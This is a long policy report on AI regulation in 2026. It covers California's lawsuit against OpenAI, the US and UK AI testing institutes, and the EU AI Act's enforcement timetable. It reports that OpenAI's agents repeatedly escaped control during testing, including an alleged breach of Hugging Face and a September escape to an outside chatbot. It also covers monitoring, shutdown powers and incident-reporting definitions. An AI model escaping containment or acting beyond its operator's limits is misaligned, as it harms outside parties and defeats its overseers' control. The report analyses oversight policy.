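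The available remedies may be another. The state is asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. SB 53 provides only a fine for breaches of its safety rules, but that fine is much larger. The state would have to prove 200 violations by both named defendants to collect the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

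The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, at most about a third. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. It is the company's own count and probably includes escapes that harmed nobody.

SB 53's definition mostly leaves out those events. Under the act, loss of control counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so OpenAI could have had dozens of escapes and owed the state no report under that clause. The attorney general got the figure through his investigation. The state alleges in its complaint that even then the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe the full set of incidents.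 NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

The complaint suggests that OpenAI's conduct has improved, but not enough. On 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, whereas in July it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before people intervened. If this account is right, OpenAI had improved its monitoring more than its ability to respond. SB 53 may have had little to do with the improvement, which followed a public embarrassment and the start of a state investigation.

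None of this has been proven, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes company spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He says the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, which seems to conflict with the complaint's charge of stonewalling, though the two sides may mean different things by cooperation.

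Older laws let the attorney general sue when SB 53 did not obviously give him a way to, which a sceptic of new AI laws could take as evidence that the old ones are enough. He sued four months after the attack, however, and still says he does not know its full background. Such suits can punish unsafe testing and perhaps deter it, but they are a poor substitute for a duty to tell the state about an escape before it reaches somebody else's servers.

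### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the breach because the state could trigger that bill in several ways. He is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report it. The bill's 72-hour reporting duty applied when an incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could have argued that a raid on one company's datasets did not raise the risk of a mass-casualty attack, but its own talk of a warning shot would have made that argument awkward.

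A faster report on the July breach would not have mattered much, since Hugging Face went public on 16 July anyway. Reporting earlier events might have helped more. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If that activity had met SB 1047's definition of an incident, and OpenAI had recognised it as one, the state could have known about the problem weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

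It is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on releasing dangerous models would not have applied, because the agents escaped during internal testing. Its shutdown rule would have helped only if OpenAI had known the agents needed to be shut down. An auditor might have noticed weak monitoring, but an annual audit could easily have come at the wrong time or looked at the wrong system. The threat of a damages suit might have made the company more careful before any test began, though nobody can show by how much.

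The replies to Wiener mostly do not address his claim. Representative Khanna argued that Congress should regulate AI, but who makes the rules has little bearing on whether this rule would have applied. Newsom's office replied that the state can update SB 53, but the act's updating process is narrow. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which decided the Hugging Face case. The legislature can still change that definition by amending the act.

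Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. That is compatible with the claim, because he described SB 53 as a bill that he and the governor had worked on until Newsom would sign it.

### California's repairs

On 9 September, two months after the attack, Newsom signed two laws about who checks AI systems. Under SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, the state will approve independent verification organisations to assess AI models. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. Bauer-Kahan said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

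Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to obtain an audit, although having one may reduce its legal liability. The laws instead regulate auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must be on the register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would compromise their judgement, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. These rules would make a later audit requirement more useful, because a company could not satisfy it by hiring an auditor with a conflict of interest.

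Neither law deals with incident reports, so the definition that let the breach go unreported stays the same. An auditor who checked OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 in July might have found that the company broke no rule by not reporting the breach. The auditor might still have asked whether the company was following the parts of its framework on internal use, and an audit is more likely to catch such a problem that way.

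Newsom went further on 18 September with Executive Order N-9-26. He brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year and asked a group of experts to recommend stronger rules. He also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, and of a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Unlike a statute, the order could take effect at once, but it could not change SB 53's definitions.

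*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer while the experts worked, examines how California should carry out the existing law. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Companies know the most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The paper treats the transparency duties as a first stage, and argues that lawmakers can write better rules once they have more information. This depends on the state receiving that information. The paper says California needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and to strengthen the organisations able to evaluate AI models.

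More than ten months after SB 53 took effect, the team still listed basic choices for the state to make: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The Midas Project's complaint and the Hugging Face breach had already raised the last two questions. The state has at least begun to hire from the small pool of people who know the subject. One of the team's writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Two others have joined Coefficient Giving, and Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 expert report, has gone to Anthropic.

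Newsom released his own experts' recommendations on 18 November, two days after the lawsuit. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts would replace much of SB 53's trust in companies with rules set by the state:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models.
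- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents.
- Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

SB 1047 included independent checks and a shutdown capability. The power to order a shutdown goes beyond that bill, which left control of shutdowns with the developer. Of these changes, wider incident reporting bears most directly on the Hugging Face case, but its value will depend on the wording. A rule covering any escape from a test environment would have applied to the breach and probably to many of the 80 incidents, while one that still required injury or great expense would have applied to few of them.

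These are still proposals. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to make them law.

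## Agencies renamed and redirected: the US and UK AI safety institutes

Newsom's experts want independent testers to check frontier models while companies are still training them. The American and British governments have each had an office for testing such models since November 2023. Both offices were originally named "AI Safety Institute", and a funder could fairly have counted each as a milestone. In both countries, another party then took power, kept the office and removed "safety" from its name.

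### What the 2023 executive order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. A president can instruct federal agencies by executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel the order the same way.

The order's strongest provision on frontier AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe how they protected the model and its weights, and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. California and New York later used the 10²⁶ threshold too.

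In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty less than 15 months after Biden had created it. Since then no federal rule has required developers to report the results of their safety tests to the government.

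The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Commerce Department, nine months to write guidelines on testing AI models and managing their dangers. NIST had published several of these by the time Trump revoked the order. Three days later, he told officials to review everything the government had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

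Biden's order did not mention an AI Safety Institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London two days after he signed the order, and the Commerce Department set it up inside NIST to do much of the work the order had assigned. The institute therefore continued after Trump revoked the order, but it had no power over companies, and the requirements they had to obey ended with the order.

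### From "safety" to "standards and innovation"

In August 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave her staff access to new models before and after release. NIST's publications included a second draft of the institute's guidelines and the results of a joint test with the UK institute, done before a model's release.

Kelly left in February 2025, and the administration did not take the institute to that month's AI summit in Paris. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without "safety" in it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft,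 and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", although the office had never regulated anyone.

According to NIST (2025), CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Some advocates of AI regulation were relieved. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

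They were right for about a year. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's AI policy, so five of the largest American developers now took part. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which let its staff see what a model could do if someone got past its protections. Officials from other agencies could join the tests, some of which could take place in classified settings.

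The center's funding did not grow to match its assigned work. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about 1/35 of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the total to about $15 million a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigned to it.

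### Two directors and a halt to reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, became head of CAISI. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. The White House forced him out after four days. Its officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware.

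His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the center still had no permanent leader.

The center's public record shrank over the same months. In May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its reports on models. Transformer covers AI policy and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.

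The halt may not have been complete. In late November, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. The center must have finished that report in the second half of June or later, so either the report appeared just before the halt or the administration made an exception. An exception for Chinese models would fit the center's stated mission, which includes assessing the AI systems of "adversaries". The center had also published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, most recently of a model it tested in April 2026.

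In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, and the final order stressed that participation was voluntary. It also told officials to write a framework for the reviews by 1 August.

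They finished on time, but on 4 August, the day the White House was to brief the industry, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. Five weeks later the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

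Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly everything of interest in them was blacked out. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of the AI industry, but he linked to the pages so readers could check his account.

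Officials have reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. Detailed test methods could help someone plan an attack, and a company may be more willing to lend testers a model without safeguards if the findings will stay private. But neither reason justifies keeping the whole document secret. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary on Homeland Security News Wire, argues that officials could safely publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its maker had connections in the White House.

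A funder could have counted the framework as a success because officials completed it by the president's deadline, but the public cannot check whether any developer has complied with it. Under SB 53, by contrast, anyone can at least read the framework a company has promised to follow.

### "Super intelligence"

The center's next change of name had little to do with its work. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 29 September Trump signed an order mandating the term "super intelligence", or SI, and that he and technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safety controls the same day. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term in official communications, though not in statutes. By mid-October CAISI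 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Its mission hardly changed. The task list on NIST's page in November 2026 opens almost exactly like the June 2025 version, but with "SI" in place of "AI". SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, reprinted the earlier list. The center is to make voluntary agreements with developers, test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and study foreign systems. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

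The list directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks". It does not mention AI systems escaping their developers' control, a danger the Hugging Face breach had shown to be real in July. The center has worked on that danger anyway, publishing voluntary guidance on 16 October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, including watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and notifying the government.

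The three agencies now define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so compromise limits or safeguards set by their operator, even if nobody is injured. OpenAI's agents very probably met this definition in the Hugging Face breach. However, the federal government has no reporting requirement for such incidents. California has one, but its officials think it did not apply to the breach.

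### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British institute, which grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as AI that helps people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal uses of AI, run jointly with the Home Office.

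The Associated Press puts the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's yearly budget, while Transformer says the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million once the American loan is taken into account. That is about what IFP thinks the American center needs. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, so it can still spend more per person.

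The British institute has kept publishing evaluations in 2026. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. These findings are better evidence of an effect on risk than a count of reports, because a company can fix a flaw once it knows about it.

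CAISI may have made findings that stayed confidential. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Still, the British institute appears to have been more useful to American companies in 2026 than their own government's testers were.

The two offices also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests, and NIST's news items include a joint project from after both were renamed.

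### Did the new names predict anything?

| | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to June 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 to autumn 2026 | CAISSI, since autumn 2026 | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Testing advanced models and writing safety guidelines | Contact point for industry, voluntary tests for national security risks, study of foreign AI | The same, with "SI" for "AI" | Understanding the most serious risks, with more weight on security and crime since February 2025 |
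| Yearly budget | About $10 million | About $10 million, plus half of a $10 million loan | About $10 million, plus what remains of the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Small team | Less than a third of the UK institute's | Small team, after departures | More than three times CAISI's |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly until February 2025 | Collin Burns for four days, Chris Fall for three months, then an acting head | Acting head, who also runs NIST | Interim director appointed in September 2025 |
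| Developers giving access | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No change announced | Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Published tests | Joint tests with the UK institute | Reports on Chinese models, then a halt in June 2026 | Guidance on incidents, but no return to regular reports by November | Evaluations throughout 2026 |

In 2025 the British and US governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes within four months of each other. Neither change ended testing immediately: it continued in Britain, and for about a year in the United States, where the renamed center signed up three more developers. The center's 2026 name is even weaker evidence of a change in its work, because the order that led to it applied to the whole executive branch.

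The American center's troubles in 2026 had more immediate causes. The White House was in a dispute with Anthropic, and was alarmed enough by Anthropic's Mythos model to take over decisions about new models. Much the same might have happened if the office had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

The June 2025 mission statement was more informative than the center's name. It emphasized foreign AI systems, and the center later published reports on Chinese models. But nothing in the statement indicated that the reports would stop, and a funder who read it closely would still have expected more public testing than took place.

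Budgets were a better guide. In 2023 and 2024, Britain had put £100 million into its taskforce, while Congress had allowed the American institute about $10 million. A small office has less to offer the companies it tests and is weakened more when people leave. Funding does not explain everything, though, because a larger budget would not have kept Burns in his job.

Legal status explains little of the difference either. The British institute is part of a government department and ministers could close it, so it has about as little legal protection as the American center. Successive British governments have wanted to keep it, but with only two institutes to compare, nobody can say how much of the outcome was luck.

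### Testing a model and acting on the result

Both institutes can examine unreleased models, but neither can order a company to change or withhold one. If a developer ignores their findings, the institutes can only tell other officials or, if their government allows it, the public.

The American government showed in 2026 that it can stop a model. It imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. But CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. Bessent and Wiles later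 pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

The people with the best technical evidence therefore did not make the decisions. Officials might clear a model that the testers thought dangerous or block a safe one whose maker they disliked. The public cannot tell whether either happened, because the test results were not published.

Testers without authority can still change what companies do. CAISI says its agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements", and OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is an example. But OpenAI gave up little by making that repair. A developer seems much less likely to delay a profitable launch on the advice of an office with no authority, especially if it would not have to disclose the advice.

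The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer finds that it has more influence across its government. It supplies evidence to regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its findings can lead to action in Britain. However, British officials have limited power over the companies that matter most, which are American.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit concerned with civil rights and technology, doubts that the government's role is clear. He asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if the largest companies are also being encouraged to test themselves or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit what hired evaluators see or stop using them. But a company could currently do the same to CAISI, because its agreements are also voluntary. A law guaranteeing access would make the government's testers different from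 hired ones.

### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information summarised by Reuters. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the report, the arrangement began about six months earlier, when Lutnick invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

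Some people see this as an opportunity, because the center might gain prominence and perhaps money if the president's advisers rely on it. The Mythos episode supports their view, since CAISI's findings had little influence while its staff worked for an agency that itself had only a marginal role in the decision. The British institute offers some support as well, since it has continued to publish despite its closeness to the center of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

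Critics fear that political officials will alter or withhold the center's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, also objects to treating model safety purely as a matter of national security. He notes that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the president's new Super Intelligence Force, and that the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member. He thinks this approach encourages secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

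So far the evidence favours the critics. The Information reported that the White House began to share control of the center in about April 2026. In the same month it removed one director, and within three months the other had resigned and the reports had stopped. The center has gained a role in the testing framework, which is some support for the hopeful view, but its regular budget has not changed. Mythos also arrived in that period, and might have made any administration more secretive. But the hopeful view depends on the center gaining money or influence, and there is little sign of either.

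Influence that depends on particular officials can also be lost when they leave. On 19 November, little more than a month after the plan became public, Axios reported that Cairncross was preparing to leave. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reports that his acting successor comes from the Pentagon, so the center's staff may soon have to win over a new superior.

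### A bill to make the center permanent

Congress could give the center a legal basis that does not depend on who holds office. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into federal law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI.

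Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule had set the ceiling at $20 million. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, and said that nobody yet knew the right number. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding. Even $100 million would only have been an authorisation, and separate spending bills would set the center's actual funding.

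A statute would make the center harder to abolish or strip of its duties, and more attractive to people deciding whether to leave well-paid jobs in industry. Burns had given up his equity to take the job and was in office for only four days. Unless the statute also limited the president's power to dismiss the director, it would not prevent the same thing from happening again.

The bill also would not require companies to hand over models or act on test results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says it would let the center do roughly what it does now, slightly better and on a slightly larger scale. The bill would order a study of whether the center needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST. Some legislators have considered moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Departments, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant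 to slow down a profitable industry.

A larger draft bill, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have the center license independent auditors and would require frontier developers to use one. Under that draft, too, developers could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Its clause overriding state AI laws was broad enough to put off most Democrats, leaving the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

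## Duties that start years after passage: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Office can give developers orders, whereas the American and British testers can only advise them. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gets its powers from the AI Act, which binds any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based. The office could not compel a developer to answer a question until August 2026, 32 months after negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on the Act. A funder could reasonably have counted that agreement, in December 2023, as the biggest milestone in AI policy so far.

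### A law that applies in stages

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but bound almost nobody that day, because its parts were set to apply from later dates. The table compares the dates first enacted, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the original text, with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 amendments.

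| What begins | Date first enacted | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and bans on some uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | The same |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The same |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | The same |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
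| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, regardless of its capability. The postponed duties therefore matter more for protecting job applicants and patients than for preventing catastrophes. The rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, bear most directly on catastrophic risk, and they were not postponed.

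The Act as passed left a year between the date those rules took effect and the date they could be enforced. Article 101, which sets the fines for model providers, and the articles that let the Commission demand information from them did not apply until 2026, although the rest of the penalties chapter applied from August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 had until 2027 to comply, as Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. One company can therefore owe different duties for two models released a month apart.

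### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties were due to begin.

One cause was missing technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but does not specify how accurate, for example, a program for sorting job applications must be. European standards bodies are supposed to turn such requirements into tests, and the law presumes that a company that follows the finished standards complies. Without them, companies and the authorities that check them have to guess what the Act requires. The standards were still unfinished in September 2025. That month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said she opposed delaying the Act, but that standards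 had to be ready and national authorities in place, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The Commission proposed the delay two months later.

National governments were late too. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI systems on their territory, and Stieffatre reported that month that penalties could not be imposed until they had done so.

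The Commission missed deadlines of its own. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during its year without enforcement powers. The Act required the panel to be in place by that August. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so nobody could send the alerts for ten of the twelve months. The procedural rules for testing models and imposing fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers they govern, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

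The Omnibus was also a product of pressure to simplify. The European Commission explains it as a response to difficulties that came up in consultations during 2025, but the package did more than move dates. It also dropped a standard format for companies' plans to monitor their systems after sale and reduced the duty to register some systems. Unfinished standards are a good reason to delay the rules, but they don't justify reducing registration.

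Postponement also weakens later deadlines, because companies will remember that those that prepared for August 2026 gained nothing over those that waited.

The EU can act faster when a duty is simple. For example, no one needs a technical standard to tell whether an app breaks the ban on "nudification" systems, which undress people in photographs. The same Omnibus added this ban, which began to apply about four months later, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

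### How far AI could move in 24 months

AI systems kept improving while companies and officials prepared. A common measure of this progress is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, it doubles six times in the 24 months between entry into force and enforcement, a 64-fold increase. If the best systems could complete one-hour tasks when the Act entered into force, they could complete 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work, by the time the Commission could impose fines. If the length doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times, and the best systems could complete tasks of about 11 hours.

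| Period | Months | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force to the start of model duties | 12 | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| Entry into force to enforcement | 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| Political agreement to enforcement | 32 | 256-fold | 24-fold |
| Postponement of the duties for high-risk uses | 16 | 16-fold | 5-fold |

These figures illustrate how much a fixed delay can matter when the technology grows exponentially. They depend heavily on the assumed doubling time, since the two used here give results that differ by a factor of six over the same 24 months.

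They do not show that risk rose 64-fold, because risk does not grow in proportion to how long a system can work alone. They also do not show that the Act was out of date by the time the Commission could enforce it. The Act's central duty is to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and because it lets providers choose the methods, it fits a 2026 agent as well as a 2024 chatbot. A law listing particular tests would have aged much worse. The 24 months also overstate the gap, because the duties were binding for the second half of that time, though without penalties.

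The Hugging Face breach illustrates the effect of the delay more concretely. It became public 17 days before the Commission's powers began, so the Commission could not have forced OpenAI to answer questions that week, but the wait was short. The lack of powers during the year before the breach probably mattered more. With them, the AI Office could have demanded access to OpenAI's models and perhaps found out how well the company contained its agents.

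### What the AI Office can demand

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking. Systemic risks include biological and chemical incidents, offensive hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

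To check all this, the Commission can use four powers in turn:

- Demand documents and information. Under *Article 91*, as the European Commission publishes it, each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
- Demand access to a model so that the AI Office or independent experts can test it.
- Require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
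- Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. According to *Article 101*, on the European Commission's website, the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

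The AI Office also has a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company can prove it complies in other ways. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for only the most advanced models, safety and security. Signatories to the safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks, give the AI Office a report on each new model, have independent outsiders evaluate the model in most cases, and report serious incidents. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law generally requires a report only if someone was.

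The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). Meta refused to sign when the Code appeared. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so signing gives a company some protection.

### Did developers change anything before enforcement began?

Defenders of the staged timetable can point out that the Code was only 23 days old when the model duties began. If the Commission had been able to impose fines that day, it would have punished companies for breaking rules that had only just been explained to them. A fine that a court later cancelled because the procedure was not ready might have weakened the law more than a year's delay did.

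They also argue that the year without fines was useful. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most providers of the most advanced models signed the Code and are carrying it out. It adds that the AI Office received information from them and held technical discussions with them on improving how they assess and reduce risk. The Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says that in one important way "nothing changes in August", because the talks will continue.

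Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, confirms part of this. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that supervision before August 2026 was "very cooperative". But companies can cooperate with a regulator without changing what they do, and he and the Commission both have an interest in the system looking sound. The Commission gives no example of a test that a company added or a launch that it delayed. Even a better safety framework would not be clear evidence that the Act had worked, because California requires frameworks too.

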